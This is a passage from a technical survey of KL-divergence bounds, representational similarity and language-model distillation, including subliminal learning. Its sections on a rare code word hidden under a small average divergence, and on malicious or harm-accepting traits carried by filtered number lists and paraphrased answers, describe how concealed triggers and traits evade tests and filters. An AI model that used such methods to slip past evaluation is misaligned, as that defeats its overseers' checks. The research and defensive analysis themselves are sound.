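From 2 nats upward, Pinsker's limit is 1 or more, which is no limit at all. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality always stays below 1:

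$$|p(A)-q(A)|\;\le\;\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}}.$$

*On f-Divergences* (2018) puts the crossover at 1.594 nats. Pinsker's limit is tighter below that value and Bretagnolle–Huber's is tighter above it.

| KL(p\|\|q) per response, in nats | Pinsker's limit | Bretagnolle–Huber limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1.594 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
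| 5 | none | 0.997 |

No proof could lower the limit of 0.997 at 5 nats by much. Suppose q writes a poem in 1 of 148 responses, and p always writes a poem, choosing among poems exactly as q does. Then KL(p||q) is log 148, or 5 nats, and the probability of a poem is 0.993 higher under p than under q. But 5 nats can also come from 500 tokens of slightly different phrasing, with no change a user would notice. A divergence of that size may still predict something useful, such as how much a model has forgotten, but only measurements can establish that.

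Even at 0.02 nats, a limit of 0.1 on the change in an event's probability is too loose to be useful if the event is rare and dangerous. The two-bucket formula gives a tighter limit. If the base model shows a behavior in 0.1% of its responses and KL(fine-tuned||base) is 0.02 nats, the fine-tuned model can show it in at most 1.2%. A behavior that starts at one in a million can rise to 0.29%, a 2,900-fold increase. Fine-tuning can also completely remove a behavior that the base model shows in 2% of its responses, because this direction of the divergence increases only slightly when the fine-tuned model stops doing something.

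These guarantees apply to the true sequence-level divergence, and 0.02 nats is very little for a whole response. Over 500 tokens, it is 0.00004 nats per token. The rounding noise that Thinking Machines Lab measured, about 0.001 nats per token, may alone add up to 0.5 nats over that length. Pinsker's inequality then allows probabilities to differ by as much as 0.5. The inequality is more useful for short answers. If the divergence is 0.001 nats on a single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question, the two models' probabilities for each letter differ by at most about 0.022.

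### What an average over prompts can hide

When a divergence is averaged over prompts, its guarantee also holds only on average over prompts. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model only on prompts that contain a certain code word, which occurs in 1 of 100,000 prompts, and KL(fine-tuned||base) on those prompts is 20 nats. The fine-tuned model could then always answer them with a response that the base model would give with a probability of only two in a billion.

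The code word adds 20/100,000 = 0.0002 nats to the average. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees that no event's probability differs between the models by more than 0.01 on a randomly drawn prompt. This bound is loose, since at most 1 in 100,000 responses has changed. It gives no protection against someone who knows the code word and puts it in every prompt.

The average is also difficult to measure. A test on 1,000 random prompts misses the code word 99% of the time and gives an estimate of zero, and resampling those prompts gives an error bar of zero width. In nearly all of the remaining tests, a single prompt contains the code word, and the estimate is 0.02 nats, a hundred times too high. A 95% chance of including the code word at least once requires about 300,000 prompts. Sampling more responses to the same prompts doesn't help, because it doesn't add any prompts that contain the code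 word.

The average does limit how common such prompts can be. No prompt has a negative divergence, so if the true average is 0.02 nats, at most 1 prompt in 1,000 can have a divergence of 20 nats or more. Reporting the largest values alongside the average helps when the sample includes an affected prompt, since 20 nats stands out from half a nat of rounding noise. Writing prompts that contain a suspected trigger takes far less effort than sampling at random until it appears.

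### When equal outputs imply equal representations

Two models can also agree in their outputs and differ in how they represent text. A language model turns the prefix x into a vector f(x), and each token y has a vector g(y), called its unembedding. The dot product of f(x) and g(y) is the token's logit, which is the input to the softmax. Below, "representation" means f(x).

The outputs can't determine these vectors completely. Doubling every f(x) and halving every g(y) leaves all the dot products, and therefore all the probabilities, unchanged. The same is true of any invertible linear map (any reversible combination of rotating, stretching and skewing), as long as the unembeddings change to compensate. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known theorem called linear identifiability. Under one condition,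 if two models give exactly the same next-token distribution after every prefix, their representations can differ only by an invertible linear map.

The argument takes only a few steps. Choose a reference token y₀. The softmax denominator cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, which leaves

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

If a second model with vectors f′ and g′ has the same probabilities, its dot products on the right must be the same too. For representations with m dimensions, take m tokens other than y₀ and make their difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix L. Do the same with g′ for L′. The m equations then become

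$$L^{\top}f(x)=L'^{\top}f'(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x)=(L^{\top})^{-1}L'^{\top}f'(x).$$

The matrix that turns f′(x) into f(x) contains only unembeddings, so it is the same for every prefix.

The last step requires L to have an inverse, which the "diversity condition" ensures. The condition requires the unembedding differences to span all m dimensions, and likewise the representations of the prefixes. A model that never used one of its dimensions would fail it, because the contents of that dimension could change without affecting any output. The vocabulary must also contain more tokens than the representation has dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues point out that GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and representations with thousands of dimensions or fewer.

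The theorem matters for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model represents internally. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true, from a weighted sum of the entries of f(x). Applying an invertible linear map to f(x) doesn't change which properties a linear probe can predict, because adjusting the probe's weights can compensate for the map. So if two models have identical outputs, linear probes can predict the same properties from either model's last layer.

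### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

No two separately trained models have identical outputs, so in practice we need to know whether nearly equal outputs imply nearly equal representations. In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar representations. However small the divergence, there are two models at least that close whose representations are far from related by any linear map. The theorem uses the average token-level divergence over inputs from a fixed source, which corresponds to comparing models on a corpus.

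The proof constructs such a pair, which is easiest to picture in two dimensions. In the first model, the unembeddings are vectors of equal length ρ arranged like the spokes of a wheel, one per token. Each input's representation points most nearly along one spoke, and that spoke's token is the model's top prediction. The second model uses the same spokes but assigns the tokens to them in a different order. Each input's representation moves with its top token to the new spoke, keeping its length and its angle to the spoke.

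Both models still predict the same top token for every input, but they differ on which tokens are next most likely, because each token now has different neighbors on the circle. For some reorderings, no linear map can turn one arrangement of representations into the other. As ρ grows, all the gaps between logits grow in proportion, and the top token's probability approaches 1 in both models. The divergence therefore goes to zero, while the representations do not change.

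KL divergence weights each token's log ratio by its probability under the first model, so even a very large disagreement about a token adds almost nothing if both models almost never produce it. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and "cat" is the top token in both models. In model p, the logit of "dog" is 10 below that of "cat" and the logit of "truck" is 20 below. Model q swaps the logits of "dog" and "truck". The models disagree by 10 on both logits, but KL(p||q) is only 0.00045 nats, because p gives "dog" a probability of 0.000045 and "truck" far less. Doubling all the gaps doubles the disagreement about the logits but reduces KL(p||q) by a factor of about 11,000.

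Nielsen and colleagues computed the divergence and the similarity of representations for pairs of models built this way. They measured similarity with the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if two sets of representations are exact linear transformations of each other and 0 if they have no linear relation. As they raised ρ from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, and the similarity never rose above 0.001.

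They chose these pairs to make the point, and ordinary training might never produce anything like them. To check, the paper compares image classifiers trained twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With two-dimensional representations, each class formed a cluster, and some clusters changed places between training runs. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one model, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55, so equally good models can arrange their representations differently. However, the models were about 1.13 nats apart, so they aren't an example of a small divergence.

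The construction also drives every prediction toward certainty, whereas language models give dozens of tokens plausible probabilities after many prefixes. A small KL divergence constrains the relative probabilities of those plausible tokens quite tightly, but barely constrains those of the long tail of implausible tokens.

### The logit distance and the price of a floor

If the trouble comes from weighting tokens by probability, an obvious remedy is to stop doing so. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, study the logit distance. They shift each model's logits so that they average zero over the vocabulary, take the difference for every token, square the differences and add them up. The square of the logit distance is the average of this sum over inputs:

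$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\,\|u(x)-u'(x)\|^2,$$

where u(x) and u′(x) are the two models' lists of logits. An implausible token counts as much as a likely one. In the example with the cat, the logit distance is 14, and it rises to 28 when the gaps double.

A small logit distance does guarantee similar representations. For representations with m dimensions,

$$\text{mean canonical correlation}\;\ge\;1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m},$$

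where μ<sub>m</sub> is the variance of the first model's logits along the least used of the m directions. The guarantee is strong when the models' disagreement is small compared with that variance, and weak when the model barely uses one of its dimensions. A related theorem covers linear probes. If a probe can read a concept from the first model, some probe on the second model can match its output to within a KL divergence proportional to the squared logit distance.

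KL divergence could inherit these guarantees if a small KL divergence implied a small logit distance. The opposite implication always holds, since the squared logit distance is at least twice the KL divergence. For the implication that matters here, Nielsen and colleagues need an additional assumption: both models must give every token a probability of at least some floor τ, below one third, after every prefix. Then

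$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\;\le\;\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The division by τ makes the bound useless for language models. Because probabilities add up to 1, the floor τ can be at most 0.00001 with 100,000 tokens, and it reaches that value only if the model gives every token the same probability. If τ is a more realistic one in ten billion, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats allows a squared logit distance of up to about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>. But the floor alone rules out anything above 5.3 × 10<sup>7</sup>, because it keeps every log-probability between −23 and 0. The KL bound is tighter than that only below 0.0000025 nats, which is hundreds of times less than the rounding noise that Thinking Machines Lab measured.

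A cleverer proof wouldn't improve the bound much. Nielsen and colleagues give a two-outcome example in which the rare outcome has probability 2τ under one model and τ under the other. The log ratio for that outcome is log 2 for any τ, while the KL divergence is less than 1.4τ. Any valid bound must therefore grow at least in proportion to 1/τ. The same example shows that using the Jensen–Shannon divergence wouldn't give a better result.

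### The distillation test on bird images

These theorems raise the possibility that a student distilled with a KL loss learns the teacher's answers but not what the teacher represents internally. The 2026 paper tests this on SUB, a set of 38,400 artificial bird images, each showing one of 33 species with one of 33 altered attributes, such as crest color or beak shape. Nielsen and colleagues trained small teacher networks with ten-dimensional representations so that both the species and the attribute could be read from the last layer. Students with the same architecture then learned from the teacher's predictions about the species. Some minimized KL(teacher||student), and others minimized the absolute or squared differences between the teacher's logits and their own. The researchers trained five teachers and, for each teacher, five students of each kind.

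Every kind of student learned the species. Linear probes recovered the attribute from 92% of the teachers' representations but only 6% of the KL students', hardly better than the 3% expected from guessing. The figure was 75% for students trained on absolute logit differences and 72% for those trained on squared differences.

The paper also reports the same comparison, without attributes, on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and on an artificial task with points in a plane and seven labels. In the table, "logit" students were trained on absolute differences, and similarity is the mean canonical correlation with the teacher.

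| Data | Student | KL(teacher\|\|student) | Label accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird images | KL | 0.645 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| | Logit | 0.151 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 1.29 | 0.48 | – | 0.52 |
| | Logit | 1.33 | 0.49 | – | 0.77 |
| Points in a plane | KL | 0.046 | 0.999 | – | 0.58 |
| | Logit | 0.006 | 0.999 | – | 0.999 |

In the bird experiment, the KL students were four times as far from the teacher in KL divergence as the logit students, even though the KL students were the ones trained to minimize it. They matched the teachers' accuracy but not their probabilities. The result therefore doesn't show that a student can be close to its teacher in KL divergence and still lose the attributes. Training with the KL loss went worse in this set-up for some reason, which may partly explain the lost attributes.

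CIFAR-100 gives a cleaner comparison because its students were almost equally far from the teacher in KL divergence but differed in similarity, 0.52 against 0.77. However, the divergence was large for all of them. The artificial task comes closest to the situation in the theorem. In that task, a student 0.046 nats from its teacher, with nearly perfect accuracy, had a similarity of only 0.58. This student was trained rather than constructed, but its representation has only two dimensions.

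The difference on the bird images probably comes from the species to which the teacher assigns almost no probability. With 33 species and ten dimensions, the teacher's logits determine its representation up to a linear map, so a student that copied all the logits exactly would copy the attributes too. Much of that information is in the logits of the improbable species, which the KL loss gives almost no weight. Nielsen and colleagues also varied the size of the students' representations. The KL students matched the teacher's species accuracy with only three dimensions, while the logit students needed six. Adding dimensions up to ten barely improved the KL students' attribute accuracy, so they seem to have learned little beyond what they needed to identify the species.

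### What carries over to language models

The theorems cover language models, whose vocabularies are usually much larger than the number of dimensions in their representations. But Nielsen and colleagues ran their experiments only on images and artificial data, using networks with 2 to 50 dimensions, and they name language models as a next step. Most of their results also assume that both models have the same number of dimensions, which often isn't true when a small student learns from a large teacher.

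Training a language model on logit differences could cause a problem that the bird test would hardly reveal. If 100 of 100,000 tokens are plausible after a prefix, 99.9% of the terms in the logit distance concern tokens that the teacher would practically never produce. Some of those logits may reflect real structure in the teacher's representation, but others may be noise, since training does little to penalize a poor ranking of implausible tokens. A small student would use its limited capacity to copy both. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and recommend the logit distance when the teacher's representation is worth preserving, not as a general replacement for KL.

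Representations also appear to agree more often than the theorem requires. The 2026 paper cites Reizinger and colleagues, who found linearly similar representations in models trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. In the 2025 paper's tests on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, across widths from 16 to 256 units. The KL divergence alone doesn't force this similarity, so something in training probably does, and Nielsen and colleagues suggest the early phase as one candidate. The amount of agreement found also depends on the measure. They cite Huh and colleagues, who found only limited agreement between models with linear measures, but more when they checked whether the same inputs were each other's nearest neighbors.

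A base model and its fine-tuned version are a special case because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. Their representations are therefore identical at first and probably remain similar after light fine-tuning. This similarity comes from the shared starting point, so it is not evidence that a small KL divergence implies similar representations in two models trained separately.

These results concern only the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues note that extending their analysis to earlier layers would require an identifiability theorem for those layers, which is an open problem. Two models with identical outputs could still compute them in different ways. Anyone who has both models' weights can run the models on the same text and fit the linear map or the probe directly, at any layer, instead of inferring representations from outputs.

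## Distillation experiments on fixed text

The bird experiment trained students to minimize KL(teacher||student) on a fixed set of inputs, and developers often distill language models the same way. The teacher runs once over a body of text, and any number of students can then train on its stored output. That output can be the teacher's probabilities or only text that the teacher wrote.

### Soft targets and temperature

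*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) set out the usual form of the method. Ordinary training uses a hard target at each position, which assigns probability 1 to the token that came next and 0 to all the others. The paper's student models learned from soft targets, which are the teacher's probabilities for every option. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a teacher whose probabilities show that "automobile" is closer to "car" than to "apple", information that a hard target doesn't contain.

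Training changes the student through the gradient of the loss at its logits. Write t for the teacher's probabilities, s for the student's and z for the student's logits. Leaving out the part that depends only on the teacher,

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})}{\partial z_j}=\frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\Big[\log\sum_i e^{z_i}-\sum_i t_i z_i\Big]=s_j-t_j.$$

The gradient for each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher gives three tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the gradients are −0.2, 0 and 0.2. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the first logit, lowers the third and leaves the second unchanged.

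Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature for both models during training so the less likely options affect the loss more. At temperature 2, probabilities of 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001 become 0.887, 0.085 and 0.028. The gradient of the KL divergence shrinks as the temperature τ rises, roughly in proportion to 1/τ². Developers usually multiply the KL loss by τ² to compensate, which matters when they mix it with the ordinary loss on hard targets.

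Song and Zheng show that at very high temperatures, the gradient after this correction approaches the difference between the two models' centered logits, divided by the vocabulary size. KL distillation then becomes the squared logit matching that preserved the attributes in the bird experiment.

### Learning from the teacher's text alone

A student can be trained to minimize the same divergence without the teacher's probabilities, by using one token drawn from the teacher as a hard target. The gradient is then s<sub>j</sub> − 1 for the drawn token and s<sub>j</sub> for every other token. Over many draws, token j is drawn with frequency t<sub>j</sub>, so the average gradient is again s<sub>j</sub> − t<sub>j</sub>. In the example with three tokens, the first logit's gradient is −0.5 in 70% of draws and 0.5 in the rest, which averages to −0.2.

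Training on whole responses sampled from the teacher also minimizes forward KL in expectation. As Nielsen and colleagues note, the student's expected loss on this text equals KL(teacher||student) plus the teacher's own expected loss, which is constant. Each response gives a one-sample estimate of the student's expected loss. Because the prefixes come from the teacher, this training targets the true sequence-level divergence, whereas training with soft targets on web text targets the next-token divergence averaged over the web text's prefixes.

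This requires text sampled at temperature 1 and kept without selection. Kim and Rush's sequence-level distillation (2016) instead trains the student on the most probable response that a search finds. The ideal student would always write that response, even if the teacher rarely does. Keeping only the teacher's correct answers also changes the target to the teacher's distribution over correct answers.

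### When the student is too small

A student with enough capacity could reach a divergence of zero in either direction. The choice of direction matters when it can't.

A student too small to distinguish "The capital of France is" from "The capital of Spain is" has to give the same next-token distribution after both. In this example, the teacher gives the right capital 90%, the other capital 0.01%, and "a" (as in "a large city") nearly all the rest. If both prefixes are equally common, forward KL is lowest when the student's distribution is the average of the teacher's two distributions, and reverse KL is lowest when it is their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1.

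| | Right capital | Wrong capital | "a" | Average loss on the teacher's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Student, forward KL | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Student, reverse KL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 2.29 |

The forward-KL student spreads its probability over everything the teacher might write after either prefix, and names the wrong capital 45% of the time. The reverse-KL student puts most of its probability on the one continuation to which the teacher gives appreciable probability after both prefixes. It names the wrong capital less often, but predicts the teacher's tokens much worse.

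Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, compared forward and reverse KL on language models with 300 million parameters, trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens. Without distillation, a student that learned from hard targets only had a loss of 2.81 in predicting real text, where lower is better. Forward KL reduced the loss to 2.75 and a mixture of the two directions reduced it to 2.78, but reverse KL raised it to 3.37.

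That is strong evidence for forward KL in this setting, but the evaluation favors it because loss on real text, like forward KL, penalizes a model for giving low probability to a token that occurs. Testing the responses that the students generate might have given a different result, as the capitals example suggests. Anshumann and colleagues cite four earlier papers in support of other losses and four in support of forward KL.

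Training with mean squared error reached only 5.38, and training with mean absolute error diverged. If these were errors in the logits, as in the earlier work the paper cites, then the logit matching that worked on bird images fails badly on a language model's vocabulary, at least without further tuning.

### Storing part of the teacher's distribution

Anshumann and colleagues estimate that storing all the teacher's probabilities for a trillion tokens of text, with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3, would take 128 petabytes. The obvious way to reduce this is to keep only the K most probable tokens. This truncation makes a measured divergence too low, but it does more harm in training, because the student learns to imitate the truncated distribution.

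The earlier formula shows how. The stored probabilities no longer add up to 1 but to some smaller number a, and the gradient becomes

$$a\,s_j-t_j \ \text{ for stored tokens},\qquad a\,s_j \ \text{ for all others}.$$

The gradient for an omitted token is always positive, so training keeps pushing its probability toward zero. For a stored token, the gradient is zero only when the student's probability s<sub>j</sub> equals t<sub>j</sub>/a, which is higher than the teacher's probability t<sub>j</sub>.

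Suppose the teacher assigns five tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, and the file keeps only the first two. The student minimizes the truncated loss by assigning those two tokens 0.625 and 0.375 and the other three zero. Its loss is then −0.18, whereas an exact copy of the teacher would get 0, so the optimizer moves the student away from an exact copy.

Anshumann and colleagues instead draw tokens at random from the teacher's distribution, with replacement, and store how often each one appears. In the example, fifty draws might give counts of 27, 13, 6, 4 and 0, so the targets would be 0.54, 0.26, 0.12, 0.08 and 0. The last token is missing from about 13% of such samples, but its average target is still 0.04. Because the gradient is linear in t<sub>j</sub>, unbiased targets give unbiased gradients.

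Sampling makes the targets noisy at each position. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a target of 0 in about 61% of cases and 0.02 or more in the others. This noise largely cancels over the roughly one million positions in a training batch in these experiments, while the error from truncation goes in the same direction at every position. For one batch, the researchers compared the gradient of all the model's parameters under each method with the gradient from full distributions. With about 12 different sampled tokens per position, the two gradients were 4 degrees apart and equally long. With the top 12 tokens, they were 58 degrees apart, and with the top 300, 30 degrees.

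Drawing tokens uniformly from the vocabulary and reweighting them also gives an unbiased estimate, but it was so noisy that training diverged.

The table gives the results for a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a 300-million-parameter student. The calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model gives its predictions and how often they are right.

| Stored per position | Loss on real text | Calibration error |
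|---|---|---|
| Nothing (hard targets) | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top 12 tokens | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top 300 tokens | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Top 50 tokens and a bucket for the rest | 2.77 | 0.4% |
| About 12 sampled tokens | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% |

Pooling the omitted tokens into one bucket fixes the calibration but does not fully fix the loss, because the student still learns nothing about which omitted tokens are more likely. Spreading the leftover probability evenly over the vocabulary gave a loss of 2.85, which was worse than using hard targets. Giving the leftover probability to the token that came next in the text worked well, but needed the top 100 tokens to reach a loss of 2.75.

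Anshumann and colleagues store each sampled token in three bytes, with 17 bits for its identity and 7 for its count. At 12 tokens per position, a trillion positions take about 36 terabytes instead of 128 petabytes. Training from the stored samples was 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as training with the teacher running alongside the student.

Stored probabilities are correct only for the prefix on which the teacher computed them. In an early version of the experiment, the teacher and student received documents packed in different orders, so many tokens followed different unrelated documents in the two runs. Distillation from these stored probabilities gave only 79% of the improvement from a live teacher. Using the same order for both and a longer context for the teacher raised this to 96%.

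### What the final loss measures

The value of a distillation loss can mislead even when its gradient is right. With sampled targets, the KL divergence computed from the stored frequencies is positive even for a perfect student, because the frequencies scatter around the teacher's probabilities. In the example with five tokens and 50 draws, it averages about 0.04 nats. Drawing new samples would not remove this error, but drawing more per position would reduce it.

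Even an accurate estimate of the divergence measures only fidelity, how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's, while developers usually care about accuracy. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distinguished the two in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021). They found that students' predictions often remained far from their teachers' even when the students had enough capacity to match them, and that a closer match did not always make a student more accurate.

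Anshumann and colleagues' larger experiment, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter students, allows a similar comparison for language models. They measured agreement by speculative decoding, in which the student proposes tokens and the teacher accepts or rejects them. The test scores are benchmark averages, taken right after distillation and again after further training to follow instructions.

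| Training signal | Loss on real text | Tokens accepted | Test score | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 2.37 | 71.1% | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| Top 12 tokens | 2.50 | 73.0% | 56.6 | 57.7 |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.40 | 73.1% | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| About 12 sampled tokens | 2.35 | 73.2% | 57.5 | 59.4 |
| Full distribution | 2.34 | 73.4% | 57.5 | 58.4 |

The student that learned from the top 12 tokens had the worst loss, yet it agreed with the teacher more often than the hard-target student and scored higher. This is probably because truncation inflates the probabilities of the top tokens without changing their order. Overconfidence increases the loss, but a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer the model gives the highest probability. Agreement tracks the scores better than loss does, but not perfectly. The full-distribution student agreed with the teacher most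 but had the second-highest score after instruction training, though a one-point difference there could easily be noise.

Students with equal losses can also differ in test scores. When the researchers trained the smaller students on 100 billion tokens, the final loss was 2.48 with hard targets, sampled targets and full distributions. The students trained on sampled targets and full distributions both scored 46.2 on the tests, while the one trained on hard targets scored 45.0.

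The benefit of matching a teacher closely also depends on how good the teacher is. Distilling from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered a small student's loss on one collection of educational web text only from 2.99 to 2.98. After the researchers trained the teacher on 50 billion tokens of that text, the student's loss was 2.96, and its test score was one point higher than the hard-target student's, compared with 0.1 points higher without that training.

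None of these numbers would show that a student had lost something the tests don't cover, as the KL students in the bird experiment lost the attributes. A student can also learn something nobody meant to teach it.

### Traits carried by unrelated text

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can pass on preferences through text that has nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

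1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every response that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. A student trains on the remaining lists, 10,000 of them in Nief and colleagues' experiments, without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student names cats more often than it did before. The same method can transfer a tendency to give malicious answers.

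Cloud and colleagues' explanation applies only when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ. The teacher's logits on any text then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the logits respond to the weights. One training step on the squared difference between the logits moves the student's weights in the direction J<sup>⊤</sup>JΔ. The dot product of that direction with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, and usually moves it closer, whatever the text is about.

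In the procedure above, the teacher's preference comes from a prompt rather than its weights. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Blank and colleagues found that such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures the signal in each number list as its log-probability under the biased prompt minus its average log-probability under several neutral prompts. For number lists generated by the biased teacher, the expected score is KL(biased||neutral) averaged over the neutral prompts, so it is positive whenever the biased prompt changes the distribution of the lists at all.

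A small divergence per token can add up to a lot of evidence over a training set. At 0.001 nats per token, about the size of the rounding noise that Thinking Machines Lab measured, 40,000 lists of 30 tokens add up to 1,200 nats. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of data and reports results consistent with this. The number of animal preferences, out of 16, that came through more strongly than every competing animal rose from 2 with 1,000 lists to 14 with 40,000. For a teacher with a malicious prompt, the share of unsafe answers from the student rose from 10.7% with 10,000 lists to 33.7% with 40,000, against 2.0% for a control student. In a separate test on preferences, repeating a small set of lists did not substitute for using new ones.

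Transfer is much weaker between different models. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by teachers that favored owls. The student chose the owl in 10.4% of answers when the teacher was the same Qwen model, 1.0% when the teacher was a Llama model and 2.1% when the teacher was Google's Gemma. Before this training, the Qwen model chose the owl in 1.1% of answers.

However, a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small open models that differ in one respect at a time. They counted the students that had a stronger preference for the animal than every control student, and measured how much those students' probability of naming it rose.

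| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The result in the last row is far more than chance would produce, but the medians exclude students that showed no clear transfer, so the typical effect across all students is even smaller than the medians.

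The effect also depends on details of training. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains an add-on. They found that the effect rises and then falls as the add-on gets larger, and disappears when training changes all the weights. A Qwen student that had acquired a preference for wolves named them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from training and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia when training all the weights, so the effect isn't purely an artifact of LoRA. Because the result can depend so much on the prompt, failing to find a trait under one prompt is poor evidence that the student didn't acquire it.

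### Divergence tokens

To find which tokens in the number lists carry the trait, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) compared teachers with different preferences on the same prefixes. They looked for divergence tokens, the rare positions where the teachers would predict different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports their finding that leaving these tokens out of the student's training loss removed most of the transfer.

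The name "divergence token" is a little misleading, because such a token can have a small token-level KL divergence. If one teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top choices differ, but the divergence is only 0.0008 nats. In the earlier two-token example, KL(p||q) is much larger, at 0.082 nats, even though both models have the same top choice.

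Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, looked for divergence tokens in more ordinary training data. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a business goal and another to avoid it. Both copies then answered the same science questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly. The students had different starting weights from the teacher, and one came from another company, IBM. Tang and Yen trained the students on the answers, then gave them a test in which an agent must choose between its goal and people's safety.

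About 2% of the tokens in the answers were divergence tokens. These were often ordinary words, so a filter for suspicious words would miss them. "How", for example, was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the harm-avoiding teacher's. Tang and Yen trained more students, leaving the divergence tokens out of the loss for some and an equal number of random tokens out for others. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the harm-avoiding teacher's student avoided harm than the harm-accepting teacher's student did.

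| Student | All tokens | Without random tokens | Without divergence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Leaving out the divergence tokens removed 28% of the gap for Qwen and 64% for Granite, compared with leaving out random tokens. Accuracy on new science questions did not change significantly. The random control rules out the possibility that the gap shrank only because the students had less to learn from.

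Still, much of the gap remained, and it was statistically significant for both students. The signal may be less concentrated than the first result suggested. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. The new lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. In Pythia, slight differences in number frequencies across many positions were often enough for transfer.

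Paraphrasing doesn't reliably remove the signal either. When Tang and Yen had another model rewrite the answers before training, the students of the two teachers still differed. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, 63–66% of the words Tang and Yen had selected from the original divergence positions were also divergence tokens in the new text.

An average over all tokens can easily hide a change of this kind. If two teachers were half a nat apart on 2% of tokens and identical elsewhere, their average divergence would be 0.01 nats. One student could learn the trait from those tokens while another learned none of it, and a difference of 0.01 nats in their loss on the other 98% would be enough to give both the same average loss. For Tang and Yen's Granite students, the choice of which 2% of tokens to leave out made little difference to accuracy but changed the gap in harm avoidance from 26.1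 to 9.5 points.

Keeping a trait out by limiting the average divergence from the original model also substantially lowers accuracy on the training task. Liu and colleagues instead penalized the trait directly. During training, they tracked the student's log-probabilities for a fixed set of test answers, chosen to distinguish the biased prompt from neutral ones, and penalized any large shift toward the biased pattern. This cut malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. A KL penalty strong enough to achieve a similar reduction lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

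## Distillation experiments on the student's own samples

A student trained on a teacher's text learns to continue that text, but after deployment it has to continue its own, including its mistakes. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being an error that never occurs in the training text, 39% of the student's 500-token responses and 99% of its 5,000-token responses will contain at least one such error. After an error, the student is continuing an unfamiliar prefix, so further errors become more likely. Researchers call this problem exposure bias.

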